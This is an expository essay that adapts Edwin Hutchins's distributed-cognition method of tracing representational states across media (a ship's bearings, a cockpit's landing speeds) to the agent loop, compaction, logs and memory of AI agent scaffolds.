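# Tracing representational states across media in AI agent scaffolds

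## Language agents and the question of where their information goes

A language agent is a software system in which a language model works through a task over many steps by calling other programs, such as a file reader, a search engine or a test runner. The language model is a trained network that takes a sequence of tokens and produces the next one. A token is a word or part of a word, which the software handles as an integer. On its own, the model answers one prompt and stops. It keeps no memory between calls, and it can write a request to run a program but cannot run the program itself, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. The agent scaffold is ordinary software that assembles the model's input, runs the programs and stores what they return.

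Developers have not settled on a name for this software. Hugging Face, which hosts models and tools for developers, uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from, and "harness" for the code that runs the loop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "harness" in its product glossary for everything around the model. The term "agent scaffold" covers both senses. In *What makes a harness a harness*, Macedo (2026) classifies a system as a harness if it has a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface through which the model can perceive and change something outside itself; active management of what enters and leaves the model's context; and at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys. Context management matters most for tracing information through an agent, since it determines what information the model receives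 at each step.

### The agent loop

Take a small repair job, invented for illustration. A program contains a function that should count the days in a period, including both the first day and the last. For 1 to 31 January it ought to return 31. It returns 30, and so a test fails (a test is a short program that runs the function and checks the result). The programmer asks an agent to fix it. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request of this sort:

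1. The scaffold assembles a context. It lists general instructions, the available tools, the permissions in force and the working directory, and puts the programmer's request at the end. All of this becomes tokens, which take up part of the context window: the tokens the model can read when it produces its next output. The window has a maximum size, which input and output share.
2. The model writes. It produces either a message to the programmer, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request for a program to do something. Here it asks for a run of the tests. Before the call it may also write reasoning text, tokens for its own later use.
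3. A program runs. The test runner executes the function, compares 30 with 31 and prints a failure message that gives both numbers. That message is the tool output.
4. The scaffold adds the tool call and the tool output to the context and sends the whole of it to the model again. In Codex the earlier prompt stays unchanged at the front of the new one.
5. The loop repeats. The model asks for the file that holds the function and receives its text, including the line `return (end - start).days`. It writes another tool call, to add `+ 1` to that line. The scaffold changes the file, a second run of the tests passes, and the model writes a closing message.

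Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes nearly the same sequence for the company's coding agent: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. The file is the part of this run that lasts. It stays on disk, where other programs can read it, and still contains the `+ 1` after the context window is gone.

Even in a run this short, the model receives only a message about the failing function, in whatever form the scaffold delivers it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists terminal output, file differences, screenshots and server responses among the raw signals that a scaffold converts into something a model can use. The information has changed form once or twice before the model starts to respond.

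In longer jobs, an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one turn, and every output takes up room in the context window. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a scaffold that checks after each tool result whether the context has passed a size limit. If it has, the scaffold triggers compaction, which replaces the contents of the window with a shorter version, usually a summary written by a model. Anthropic says that Claude Code's summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code but may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. Claude Code then rereads the project's main instruction file from disk, so a rule in that file survives compaction, while the same rule typed into the conversation might not.

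A handoff is the point at which one agent or context stops and another continues from what it was given. In an engineering post on long-running agents, Anthropic contrasts this with compaction, in which the same agent continues with a shortened history. After a reset, a new agent starts with an empty context window and a document describing the state of the work and the next steps. The post also describes a planner, a generator and an evaluator that communicate by writing and reading files. These arrangements change quickly. Anthropic's engineers needed resets for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to end its work early as the window filled, but dropped them for Opus 4.5, which largely did not. Information may therefore take quite different routes through two versions of a scaffold doing the same job.

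Most scaffolds keep a log, the time-ordered record of a run. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a plain text file, which makes an agent far easier to observe than most working groups of people. However, the log is imperfect evidence of what the model can access at a given moment, because a fact can be in the log but not in the context window. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted system that stores the full log separately, while the scaffold selects events from it and may transform them before the model reads them.

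The other weakness is that parts of the log may be unreadable. According to Bolin, Codex shows a summary of the model's reasoning and carries the reasoning itself forward in encrypted form. Its current compaction method also returns an encrypted item, which Bolin says preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. An outside observer can see that these encrypted items pass from one step to the next, but can't see what they contain.

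### Distributed cognition in outline

Cognitive scientists met a similar problem in human work long before language agents existed. Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation aboard a navy ship and later work in airline cockpits, found that no account of one person's thinking explained how the job got done. This work grew into distributed cognition, an approach that takes people and their instruments together as the unit of analysis and studies how that system represents information and transforms one representation into another.

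In *Distributed Cognition*, Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) base the approach on two principles. The first, about boundaries, is that something is part of a cognitive process because of its functional relationship to the other parts, wherever it is located. The second, about mechanisms, is that moving an object or passing a note to a colleague can be as much a cognitive event as handling symbols inside a head. Whether a process is cognitive therefore doesn't depend on whether it takes place in one brain or between several.

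They also describe three ways a process can spread out, and the repair job has an example of each. Work may be spread across the members of a group, as when an agent passes a search to a second agent and receives a summary. It may depend on coordination between internal and external structure, as when the model produces the edit, the test runner makes the comparison and the file holds the result. And it may extend over time, so that the product of an earlier event changes the nature of a later one. The January test, perhaps written months before, turned the open-ended task of judging the function into the much easier one of reading a failure message.

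Hollan and colleagues present distributed cognition as a perspective on all cognition, not a special variety of it, so calling a coding agent "distributed" is not a discovery. On this view, the analyst chooses the boundary, and the choice is a good one if it reveals something that a narrower boundary hides. There is some reason to expect that a wider boundary will do so here. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on these systems, notes that a capacity missing from the bare model may appear at the level of the system. In its example, the cooperative card game Hanabi, adding steps of explicit reasoning and verification turned failed coordination into reasonable play. Someone who tested only the model would have concluded that it could not coordinate, while a test of the whole system would have shown coordination but little about what made the difference.

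As part of this approach, Hollan and colleagues also call for an event-centred ethnography, which records what people do with what they know in enough detail to analyse afterwards. They expected automatic recordings of people's interactions with computers to become an increasingly important source of data. The log of an agent run is such a recording, and the scaffold produces it routinely.

### Which media, and which steps did the computing

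When an agent gets an answer right, we can ask which media the information passed through and which steps did the computing. The January repair shows why one of these questions is harder to answer than the other.

The wrong answer, 30, begins as a number in the memory of a running program. The test runner turns it into characters in a failure message, next to the correct value, 31. The scaffold passes the message on, and it becomes tokens in the context window. The model may then write in its reasoning text that the count is one day short. The next tool call contains `+ 1`, and so does the file on disk once the call runs. On the second run, the program adds one to 30 and returns 31. A patient reader could recover nearly all of this route from the log.

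It is harder to say where the computing happened. The test runner compared two numbers and the repaired function performed an addition, and both steps are code that anyone can inspect. But something also had to produce the `+ 1` after the test reported "30, expected 31". Perhaps the model worked out the difference between the numbers. Or perhaps it ignored them, because forgetting to count the first day when subtracting two dates is one of the most common mistakes in programming, and the line of source code was enough to prompt the usual correction. Either process could leave exactly the same log, so we can't tell from the 30's presence in the context window before the edit whether it caused the edit.

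The passing test doesn't show which information the edit depended on either. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a correct final answer does not reveal which evidence supported it, whether the tool calls were justified, or how stored memory shaped the decisions. In practice, if the edit depended on the numbers, a scaffold that trims failure messages to save space will break the repair. If it depended on the source line, trimming will do no harm, but the agent may "correct" a similar line elsewhere that was already right.

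### Who does the tracing

Reviews of agents have begun to use Hutchins's vocabulary. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) cite Hutchins when they describe the scaffold as a cognitive environment, with the operative intelligence spread over model parameters, memory stores, tools, protocols and runtime constraints. They adopt the tradition's engineering lesson, that the boundary between agent and environment is a design choice, but decline its stronger claims about what minds are. Their passage on Hutchins lists the parts among which the work might be divided, but does not follow a piece of information through a run.

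Other 2026 papers stay closer to the method but apply it to people. *Channels and Substrates* (2026) follows information among human data analysts, from notepad to spoken instruction to typed query to display and back to handwritten notes. It describes each transformation as preserving meaning while adapting to the new medium. That assumption would be risky for language agents, since Anthropic reports that instructions can disappear in a summary. *Interaction-Centered Intelligence* (2026) also draws on Hutchins to discuss creative work that people and AI systems do together.

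Software researchers have studied large numbers of agent logs, mostly by classifying and counting steps. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) summarises several such studies. Majgaonkar and colleagues found that failed runs were 12 to 82% longer than successful ones. Bouzenia and Pradel found that the stated thought and the action taken disagreed in only 0.5 to 4.8% of steps, but that this disagreement correlated strongly with failure. *Inside the Scaffold* objects that such work treats the agent as a black box. Shorter runs may succeed more often because the scaffold stops them early, searches efficiently or has a small step budget, and run length alone doesn't show which. More recent papers pay more attention to the course of a run. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) argues for evaluating behaviour along the way as well as success at the end, and *Projecting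 the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026) mainly studies the agent's path through a body of code. The second paper is the closest in spirit to Hutchins, though it compares whole paths and does not follow a single item along one.

Engineers working on security, auditing and debugging do most of the tracing, which they call provenance, lineage or information-flow tracking. Wang and colleagues review 71 works in this area, 24 of them from 2026. The fields barely share a vocabulary. Attribution researchers call a retrieved passage "evidence", people who build retrieval systems call it "context", and people who work on security call it a "taint source". The review's search began from fifteen works, which include provenance standards, classic computer security papers, fact-checking benchmarks and tools for monitoring agents, but nothing from cognitive science.

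The separation has left a question that neither group seems to have studied. A provenance record of the January repair would link the failure message to the edit, and a good one would include the type of link. Hutchins would also have wanted to know what form the information took before and after the link, and how the change of form affected the work that remained. For instance, printing 30 and 31 side by side may have left the model with less to work out than a bare report of failure would have. As of December 2026, seven searches of a preprint server and two of the wider web had found no published study that follows one piece of information through a complete agent run in this way. These searches can't rule one out, and such a trace could easily have gone unnoticed in a debugging report whose writer had never heard of Hutchins.

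## How Hutchins traced a ship's position and an aircraft's landing speeds

Hutchins (1995) opens *Cognition in the Wild* with a day in November 1980 that he spent on the navigation bridge of a US Navy ship. He was aboard to study what the steam plant operators knew about their work, but the book on navigation grew out of that day. Its central case is the crew of a helicopter carrier entering San Diego harbour. In *Review Symposium*, a set of reviews of the book, Keller and Bazerman (1996) describe a team of up to ten people who work out the ship's position, usually every three minutes. No member is aware of everything happening, and Hutchins followed the information rather than any one person.

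In Hutchins's description, a medium is anything whose configuration can carry information in the system, such as a chart or a telephone line. A representational state is a configuration of a medium that stands for something relevant to the task. A re-encoding produces a state in one medium from a state in another, and propagation is the passage of information through a series of re-encodings. A trace is an account of a run that lists these states and shows which produced which.

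### One bearing, from the landmark to the chart

The bearing of a landmark is its direction from the ship, in degrees clockwise from north. Suppose that a lighthouse lies at 120 degrees, somewhat south of east. To get that direction onto the chart, the crew uses two instruments that need explaining. The alidade is a telescopic sight with a compass scale. The hoey is a plotting tool, which *Hoey Position Plotter* describes as a semicircular celluloid disc, marked in degrees, with a jointed arm that the user can set to any bearing without calculation. The crew repeats this sequence, called the fix cycle, for each landmark:

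| Medium | State | Operation | Person's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alidade | The hairline lies at 120 on the scale | The observer points the sight at the lighthouse | Recognise the right landmark and keep it in the sight |
| Phone circuit | The spoken digits "one two zero" | The observer reads the scale and speaks | Read at the announced moment, and report without talking over anyone |
| Bearing log | The written digits 120 | The recorder writes down what comes over the phone | Hear the digits and copy them |
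| Hoey | The arm stands at 120 on the disc | The plotter moves the arm | Match a number to a mark on a scale |
| Chart | A pencil line running through the printed lighthouse | The plotter lays the hoey on the chart and draws | Align the tool with the landmark and with the chart's north |

The recorder reads the digits aloud to the plotter, which also creates a short-lived state between the log and the hoey. The pencil line is a line of position, meaning the ship must lie somewhere on it. Two such lines fix the ship's position where they cross.

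Blomberg, in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, quotes a 1990 passage in which Hutchins says that each device holds a transformed version of the previous state, and that each transformation is trivial for the person who performs it. Done in the right order, these transformations together compute the ship's position. Blomberg accepts this description of the steps but questions whether it is enough to make the team a cognitive system.

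The bearing changes format twice, from an angle between the ship and a lighthouse to three digits, and then back to an angle on the hoey. In a mariners' forum thread, *One Knot (could have been) Equal about 1.5 Degrees*, a reader of the book says Hutchins calls measuring a bearing an analog-to-digital conversion and plotting it a digital-to-analog one. The digits are easy to pass on by telephone, and two people can copy them without knowing where the lighthouse is. But a mistake in them is hard to notice because the wrong digits can still form a valid bearing in another direction, as when the observer says "one zero two" for 120.

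In another thread on the same forum, about Hutchins's 1990 paper *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a mariner who served on navy bridges from 1972 to 1987 recognised the procedure as Hutchins described it, which provides a small independent check. The mariner added that a second team was plotting the position by radar at the same time, for comparison and as a backup in case visibility dropped. The book mentions that team, but the 1990 paper doesn't. A trace of one process can therefore be accurate and still omit a second process that produces the same result.

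### Why the plotter notices a wrong bearing and the observer doesn't

Two lines of position almost always cross, so if one bearing is wrong, the plotter still gets a clean intersection, but in the wrong place. The crew therefore takes a third bearing. Three accurate bearings give lines that nearly meet at a point, enclosing a small triangle because no measurement is perfect. If one bearing is wrong by a few degrees, its line rotates around the landmark and misses the point where the other two cross, which makes the triangle larger.

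A line drawn from a landmark at distance *d* with an angular error *e* misses the ship's true position by *d* × sin *e*. If the lighthouse is two nautical miles away and the error is three degrees, the line misses by about 190 metres, which a plotter will see at once on a harbour chart. Hutchins remarks in *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things* that a navigator's anxiety is generally proportional to the size of the triangle.

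The observer has no comparable display. In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins watched navigation teams on several ships and found surprisingly high rates of error, though the final output looked fine because the teams caught and corrected virtually all of their mistakes. They write that detecting an error requires access to the faulty behaviour or some sign of it, knowledge of what the result should be, attention, and a suitable perspective. An observer who misreads the scale has better access to the error than anyone else, and he knows what the number is for. But his job only requires him to read and report three digits, and observers often work as "meter readers" who don't think of the number as a direction. The plotter has to turn the number back into a direction to draw the line, so he is more likely to notice an implausible one.

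Seifert and Hutchins also explain why the plotter is good at working out what went wrong. Navigators start in the simple jobs of gathering data and move up to processing it, so the plotter who sees a large triangle has usually worked at the alidade and made the same mistakes. The paper also suggests changing the observer's equipment. The gyrocompass showed only part of its scale, and displaying the full 360 degrees might remind observers that they were reporting a direction and help them catch their own errors.

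The triangle can show that there is an error somewhere in the chain, but it doesn't identify the bad bearing. It can also miss an error that all three bearings share. If the compass is off by the same amount for every sighting, the triangle usually opens up. But when the ship and the three landmarks lie on one circle, the three wrong lines still meet at a point, because the angles between the landmarks are the same from anywhere on that arc of the circle. That point is not the ship's true position. Agreement among several states is weaker evidence when they all come from the same faulty source.

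### Four landing speeds in an airliner

Hutchins next applied the method to a much smaller task in an aircraft. *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* examines the descent and landing of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet with two pilots. An airliner's wing is shaped for fast flight and can't hold the aircraft up at landing speed, so as the aircraft slows, the pilots extend panels called slats and flaps, which enlarge the wing. Each wing setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight. Flying below that speed risks a stall, in which the wing stops producing enough lift. Extending the panels at too high a speed puts heavy loads on them. The pilots therefore need the right speeds at the right moments late in the flight, when they are busiest.

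They prepare about 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while things are still quiet. An instrument on the panel displays the aircraft's gross weight, which in Hutchins's example is 121,600 pounds. The cockpit carries a booklet of cards, usually one for every 2,000 pounds, and the pilot who isn't flying opens it at the nearest weight, 122,000 pounds. That card has eight speeds printed on it. Four of them matter most here:

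- 227 knots, the minimum with slats and flaps retracted
- 177 knots, the minimum with slats extended and no flaps
- 152 knots, the minimum with flaps at 15 degrees
- 128 knots, the landing speed with flaps at 40 degrees

Each card in the booklet lists a weight and its landing speeds, so the crew gets the right speeds by choosing the card for the right weight, without calculating them. The open booklet also shows which weight the crew used, so anyone can later check it against the weight display a few inches above.

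The pilot who isn't flying then says the speeds aloud, and the other pilot reads them back. Each pilot slides four small pointers, called speed bugs, around the rim of an airspeed dial to 227, 177, 152 and 128 knots. This re-encoding leaves out the other four numbers on the card, such as the 155 knots for flaps at 11 degrees, but the card stays in view in case someone wants them.

The media hold the speeds for different lengths of time. The booklet lasts for the life of the aircraft, and the crew never alters it. Speech is gone as soon as it is spoken, but it reaches a pilot whose eyes are occupied. The bugs stay set for one approach, even if the crew is interrupted. The pilots also form memories of the numbers, but Hutchins says that without more evidence nobody can know how good those memories are or how long they last.

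### From remembering numbers to watching a needle

Ten to fifteen minutes later the aircraft begins to slow and the dial's needle moves down the scale. The pilot watches the needle approach a bug and judges whether the two are close together. Without the bugs, the pilot would have to recall 227, read the current speed, compare the two numbers and remember which wing setting came next.

Once the bugs are in place, the pilot doesn't need to read the speeds they mark, but has to remember what each bug means. The dial has no label for "slats out, no flaps", so the pilot has to see the space between two bugs as the region for that setting. When the needle nears the edge of a region, the flying pilot calls out the name of the next setting, and the other pilot moves a lever to the matching label, changing the shape of the wing.

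Hutchins concludes that the speed bugs reorganise the task so that the pilot has to remember less. They don't improve the pilot's own memory, so he considers it a mistake to call them a memory aid for the pilot. In his account, the pilots and instruments do the remembering together. By "memory" he means creating states that the system saves and later uses to organise what happens, so he can write that a cockpit remembers.

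His best example is a fifth pointer, which is orange and built into the dial. Pilots call it the salmon bug, and it marks the speed the aircraft is supposed to hold. On the final approach, the pilot who isn't flying must call out whenever the speed strays more than five knots from the target. The pilot can check this without subtracting one speed from the other, because the base of the salmon bug is about ten knots wide on that part of the scale. If the needle points at any part of the bug, the speed is within five knots of the target.

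Pilots found this use for the base, which no designer had planned. The engineer who wrote the instrument's specification for the Boeing 757 and 767 told Hutchins that it didn't give the base's width. The draughtsmen made the base ten knots wide so that it would be easy to find and would never hide more than one large mark on the scale. An analyst who worked from the specification or the operations manual would have missed the pilots' use of it.

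The finding matters when someone replaces the instrument. In *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow*, Hutchins discusses speed tapes, the moving strips of numbers that have replaced round dials in many cockpits. A tape displays the airspeed accurately and legibly, but pilots complained that they were uncomfortable with tapes and found it hard to say why. With the round dial, they could tell out of the corner of an eye whether they were fast or slow, and see the full range of speeds the aircraft could fly at. The tape gives the same number but leaves the pilot more to work out. Hutchins adds that at least one fatal accident has been linked to a loss of speed awareness with a tape.

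### Why the account starts outside the pilots

The speeds paper describes the same half hour three times. The first description gives the procedure as a pilot might: work out the weight, post the card, set the bugs, slow down in stages, extend the flaps. The second covers the representations that anyone in the cockpit can observe and what happens to them. Only the third covers what goes on in the pilots' heads. The book on ships, *Cognition in the Wild*, follows a similar order. Its contents run from the world to the alidade, the phone circuit and log, the hoey and the chart, and then to a section called "Stepping Inside the Cognitive System".

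Someone who reads only the procedure's instruction to "call out deviations of more than five knots" will assume that the pilot does mental arithmetic. Describing the dial first prevents this mistake, because it shows that the arithmetic is optional. Hutchins argues that a description of what is outside the pilots' heads captures their cognitive tasks better than the procedure does, because it specifies what each pilot has in front of them and what remains to be done.

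To set one speed bug, a pilot must remember a number, find its place on a scale where some marks have no printed value, and slide the pointer there. Swapping two digits is probably the most common error. A pilot who reads several speeds before setting any of them has more to remember, and another task involving speech can easily interfere with that memory. Hutchins infers all this from the layout of the card and the dial and from earlier psychological research on memory.

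Describing the cockpit's instruments and speed cards limits what might be happening in a pilot's head but doesn't settle it. A pilot who could use the width of the salmon bug might subtract anyway. An experienced pilot might also remember roughly what speed to expect at this weight, and use that to catch a wrong speed card. The description of the dial shows that a simple visual judgement would be enough, but not that pilots rely on it every time.

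### A recorded crew

Hutchins describes his account in the speeds paper as "somewhat stylized". It traces how the job normally goes rather than what a particular crew did. He had observed more than 100 flights from the cockpit, trained on several airliners and studied recordings of crews in simulators, but he built the example from an airline's operations manual. He left out transcripts because he thought they would overwhelm readers who don't fly.

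In *Distributed Cognition in an Airline Cockpit* (1996), Hutchins and Tove Klausen analysed a video recording of a three-person crew in a flight simulator. At one point, air traffic control clears the aircraft to a higher altitude. The new altitude arrives as speech over the radio, a crew member reads it back, and it ends up as a setting on the altitude alerter, a device that warns the crew if the aircraft strays from the set altitude. Somebody had to remember the number between the speech and the setting, so Hutchins and Klausen inferred a state in a pilot's memory that the camera couldn't record. They could also establish who could hear the radio, and therefore who could have noticed a wrong setting.

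A trace of this kind can guide a change in procedure. In the late 1980s a major airline wanted fewer aircraft to miss their assigned altitudes. Under its new rule, one pilot sets the altitude, announces it and keeps pointing at the display until the other pilot reads the number aloud. Hutchins draws the paths that the number takes to each pilot and counts the places where two versions arrive together and a pilot can compare them to catch an error. The standard procedure has four such places and the new one has eight, though a tired crew may not make the comparisons.

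### Timing, forgetting and the navigator's hands

Roth, Mavin and Munro (2015), in *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, object that this kind of account doesn't adequately describe how a cockpit works. They drew on pilots' spoken commentary, debriefings after simulator assessments, and sessions in which pilots watched recordings of their own flying. They argue that much of flying depends on bodily knowledge organised in time, as practised flows of action that they call "kinetic melodies". These flows become noticeable when pilots who fly more than one type of aircraft begin a sequence in one cockpit that belongs to another. They use this idea to explain how a cockpit "forgets" speeds or fails to calculate them.

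The criticism is only partly fair about timing. Hutchins does record when the crew sets the bugs and when they use them, and much of his argument is about moving work from a busy period to a quiet one. Navigation is also timed, with the observers reading their bearings at an announced moment. He says much less about what leads a pilot from one action to the next. The criticism seems right about forgetting. Hutchins had never seen a crew fail to compute and set the approach speeds, so his material could hardly explain how a crew fails. He lists many checks that the posted card makes possible, but concedes that nobody can predict how many a crew will carry out.

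A trace can therefore show that a state existed without showing that anyone used it. The right card may be on display and the bugs set correctly, but pilots halfway through a familiar sequence may not look at either. A list of the states in order would not distinguish that flight from one in which the pilots used the card and bugs.

Hutchins came to a related criticism of his own work. On one of the ships he studied, the main gyrocompass failed as the ship entered a narrow channel. The crew then had to calculate each bearing from a magnetic compass:

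true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing

Variation is the difference between magnetic north and true north, deviation is the compass error caused by the ship's own magnetism, and the relative bearing is the landmark's direction measured from the ship's bow. The crew left out deviation and plotted 38 lines of position with various versions of the incomplete sum before somebody realised a term was missing. Nothing in the sequence of calculations led up to this discovery, and in *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, Hutchins says that his 1995 analysis was "disembodied" and failed to explain it.

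Hutchins went back to the video and looked at the plotter's hands. The plotter had a large triangle on the chart, so he laid the hoey along one line and turned it slightly clockwise to see what would make the triangle smaller. He did the same with the second line. He then said the third bearing, 120, aloud while the hoey was still lying on the chart, picked it up, and moved its arm towards 120 on the scale, where turning clockwise means a larger number. All three bearings needed to be slightly larger, and a small amount missing from every bearing looks very much like a missing term in the sum. Hutchins admits that the last step, from this pattern to the idea of deviation, can't be observed, and his explanation of it is a plausible guess. But the actions that prepared the way for it in the preceding few seconds were visible, and a trace that kept only the official results, the logged numbers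 and pencilled lines, would have omitted them.

### The method as a procedure

An analyst who wants to repeat this kind of study on another system can work in the following order.

1. Choose one item of information and the stretch of activity in which it matters. Write down where it enters and what finally depends on it.
2. Describe the task as a competent practitioner would, including the rules and the division of labour.
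3. List every medium that could hold the item during that stretch. Include the ones that can't be observed, such as a person's memory, and mark them as inferred. Look for parallel routes, like the radar team's.
4. Write out each state in its exact form. "The bearing" is too vague, since a hairline on a scale and three digits on paper differ in what people can do with them. Note who or what has access to each state, and how long it lasts.
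5. For each re-encoding, name the operation and whatever else it drew on. The plotter needs the chart as well as the number. Record what the new state leaves out and what it makes easier to see.
6. Mark the places where two versions of the item can be compared, and check whether they have independent origins.
7. Work out what is left for each participant to do, given what is in front of them. Separate what the task requires of them from what would merely be sufficient.
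8. Test the result against a recording of an actual run. Add the times, note any state that nobody used, and look for actions that the official procedure doesn't mention.

The first seven steps closely follow Hutchins's published analyses. The eighth combines Hutchins and Klausen's joint work, the return to the ship video, and the objection from Roth, Mavin and Munro.

Ann Blandford and Dominic Furniss later turned the approach into a documented method for designers, DiCoT (Distributed Cognition for Teamwork), which they developed in a study of a London ambulance control room. A DiCoT analyst builds separate models of the physical layout, the flow of information and the artefacts people use, and checks each against principles from the distributed cognition literature. One principle concerns the "horizon of observation", meaning what each person can see or hear of the others' work, which Seifert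 and Hutchins had used to explain who learns from whose mistakes. DiCoT is better suited than Hutchins's own papers to questions about a whole workplace, such as where to seat a dispatcher. Someone following a single item would rely mainly on the information-flow and artefact models, and would still have to put the states in order and work out which produced which.

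## What counts as a medium and a representational state in a scaffold

Media are harder to tell apart in a scaffold than on a ship's bridge, where the telephone, the log and the chart are separate objects. During the January repair, the number 31 appears in the test file, the test runner's memory, the failure message and then the context window, perhaps more than once. All of these may be on one computer, and the characters may be identical. To trace the number, an analyst needs a rule for deciding which of them are separate states.

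### Hutchins's wording, tightened

*Cognition in the Wild* treats computation as the propagation of representational state across a variety of media. Hutchins wanted a single vocabulary for what happens inside and outside the navigators' heads, without committing to a particular account of how the inner part works. According to the underlying definitions quoted in Perry's *Some simple definitions in Distributed Cognition (DCog)*, a representational state is a configuration of a medium's elements that "can be interpreted as a representation", and states propagate when people or devices coordinate the media with one another.

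Coordination can involve selection as well as copying. In the cockpit, the crew uses the aircraft's weight to select the card that lists the landing speeds, and Hutchins describes the weight as a filter on a written memory. A database query works similarly: a customer number picks out a record, which supplies everything else. A new state can therefore have several sources, so a trace that allows only one source per state will be wrong about queries, and probably about most of what a model writes.

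"Can be interpreted" is too loose for a scaffold. With enough ingenuity, somebody could interpret the length of a file or the time of a tool call as a representation of almost anything. The definition has to include a reader, and the reader has to know something. Zhang and Patel (2006), in *Distributed cognition, representation, and affordance*, give the example of multiplying 965 by 273 on paper. The shapes and positions of the digits are on the page, while the value of "5" and the multiplication table are in the person's head. These definitions take both points into account:

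- A medium is a part of the system whose configuration can vary and which some component can read. A component may be the model, a program, the scaffold or a person.
- A representational state is a configuration of a medium, lasting for an unbroken stretch of time, that stands for something relevant to the task and that some component could use in that way.
- A re-encoding is the production of a state in one medium or format from one or more states in another. Information propagates through a series of these.

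The definition requires only that a component *could* use a state, so a speed card that neither pilot looks at still counts as one.

Two configurations are separate states if one could change or disappear while the other stayed as it was, even if their contents match exactly. One state can also stand for two things, as when a navigator reads the same position of a pair of dividers as a distance or as a speed. To find the ship's speed, the navigator sets the dividers to the distance covered in three minutes and holds them against a scale of yards. If the tip falls on the mark for 1500, the ship has gone 1,500 yards, and dropping the last two zeros gives its speed, 15 knots.

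### Data, messages, memory and log entries

Data is content considered apart from its location. The 31 in the test file and the 31 in the failure message are the same data but two separate states, and at first the model has access only to the one in the message.

A message is something one component delivers to another. It may contain several states. The failure message, for example, includes the actual count, the expected count and the name of the function. Information can also propagate without a message, as when one agent writes a file and another happens to open it the next day.

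Hutchins and software developers use the word "memory" differently. For Hutchins, it is the process of saving a state and using it later. In agent software, it usually means a component, such as a database of notes. An ordinary source file can therefore serve as memory in Hutchins's sense, while a note in the "memory store" doesn't if no query ever returns it.

A log entry records that something happened and is stored as a configuration on a disk. In many runs no part of the agent reads the log, so an entry is evidence about the agent's states but is not one of them. If the agent searches its own log, an entry can become one of those states, because it can then affect what the agent does next.

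### The media of a scaffold

This table describes a typical scaffold, and particular products differ from it in places.

| Medium | How long a state lasts | Who can read it | Can it change in place? | Address | Are copies exact? | How much fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Until compaction, a reset or the end of the session | The model and the scaffold | Only the scaffold can alter it, between calls | Usually none | Yes, when the scaffold resends it | A fixed number of tokens, shared with the output |
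| Reasoning text | Often one turn, sometimes longer | The model; others may get only a summary | No, but later text can correct it | None | Yes, if the scaffold carries it forward | The model's output limit |
| Tool-call arguments | Briefly in the program, longer in the context | The model, the scaffold and the program | No; the model has to make a new call | Call identifier | Yes, from the model to the program | The model's output limit |
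| Tool output | Briefly in raw form, longer in the context | The scaffold; the model gets what the scaffold passes on | The scaffold may shorten it | Call identifier | Yes, up to any cut | The scaffold's size limit |
| File | Until something overwrites or deletes it | Any program with permission; the model through a tool | Yes | Path | Yes, byte for byte | Disk space |
| Program variable | Until the program reassigns it or exits | The program; the model only if the program prints it | Yes | A name, valid inside the program | Yes inside the program, but printing may round | The computer's working memory |
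| Database or memory store | Until deletion or expiry | Programs with access; the model through a query | Yes | A key or a search query | Yes, though the stored text may itself be a summary | Disk space, but a query returns only a little |
| Message to another agent | Until the recipient's context loses it | The sender, the recipient and the scaffold | No; the sender can only send a correction | Sometimes an identifier | Yes, in delivery | The recipient's free context |

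Some of the rows overlap because reasoning text, tool-call arguments and tool output are all in the context window while the model is using them. They have separate rows because scaffolds handle them differently. A scaffold passes arguments to a program but generally doesn't pass reasoning text, and it may drop old reasoning text while keeping the tool output next to it.

The column on copies describes copying by software. A program copies a file exactly, but a model that retypes a long identifier from its context may get a character wrong, much as a pilot may swap two digits between the card and the dial. So the link between two states, such as a number in a tool output and that number in a later file, may be reliable or unreliable depending on whether code or the model copied the number.

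Hutchins compares the cockpit media by how long a representation lasts, which sense the pilot uses to perceive it, how easily other activity disrupts it, and whether it competes with other tasks for the same sense. The ink on the printed card lasts, and the speeds it shows stay correct for as long as the aircraft flies. A file also lasts, but its contents can become wrong, as when a note that "all tests pass" remains on disk after an edit that breaks the tests.

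Which sense a medium uses matters much less in a scaffold than in a cockpit. One pilot can spare the other's eyes by reading a speed aloud, but everything that reaches a model takes up space in the same context window. The closest equivalent in a scaffold is to move material out of the window, into a file or to a second agent.

### Channels and blocks

Two works from June 2026 divide up media more finely than the table does, and in different ways.

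*Channels and Substrates* uses "substrate" for a medium, and its examples include a variable in a running program. An interface is the boundary between two substrates, and a channel is an attribute of a substrate that carries information across an interface. A screen is one substrate, but position, length and colour are separate channels on it. Speech likewise has separate channels for words, intonation and voice quality. Some channels depend on others. For example, a mark on a screen can't have a colour without also having a position.

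The paper is about people working with displays and headsets, but the idea also applies to a failure message. The message's channels include its characters, the label that marks it as tool output, and its position as the latest item in the context. The label matters because "delete the old files" is an instruction if it comes from the user and possibly an attack if it comes from a web page. A scaffold could change the label without changing the words, so the label and the words are two states under the counting rule.

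In this model, a channel's precision depends on how someone has set it up. For example, a touch-sensitive surface can register the fine tip of a stylus or the broad shape of a palm, and a program may hold an average to sixteen digits but print it to two. The paper calls its model descriptive, using it to reanalyse existing systems and leaving the design of new ones to later work.

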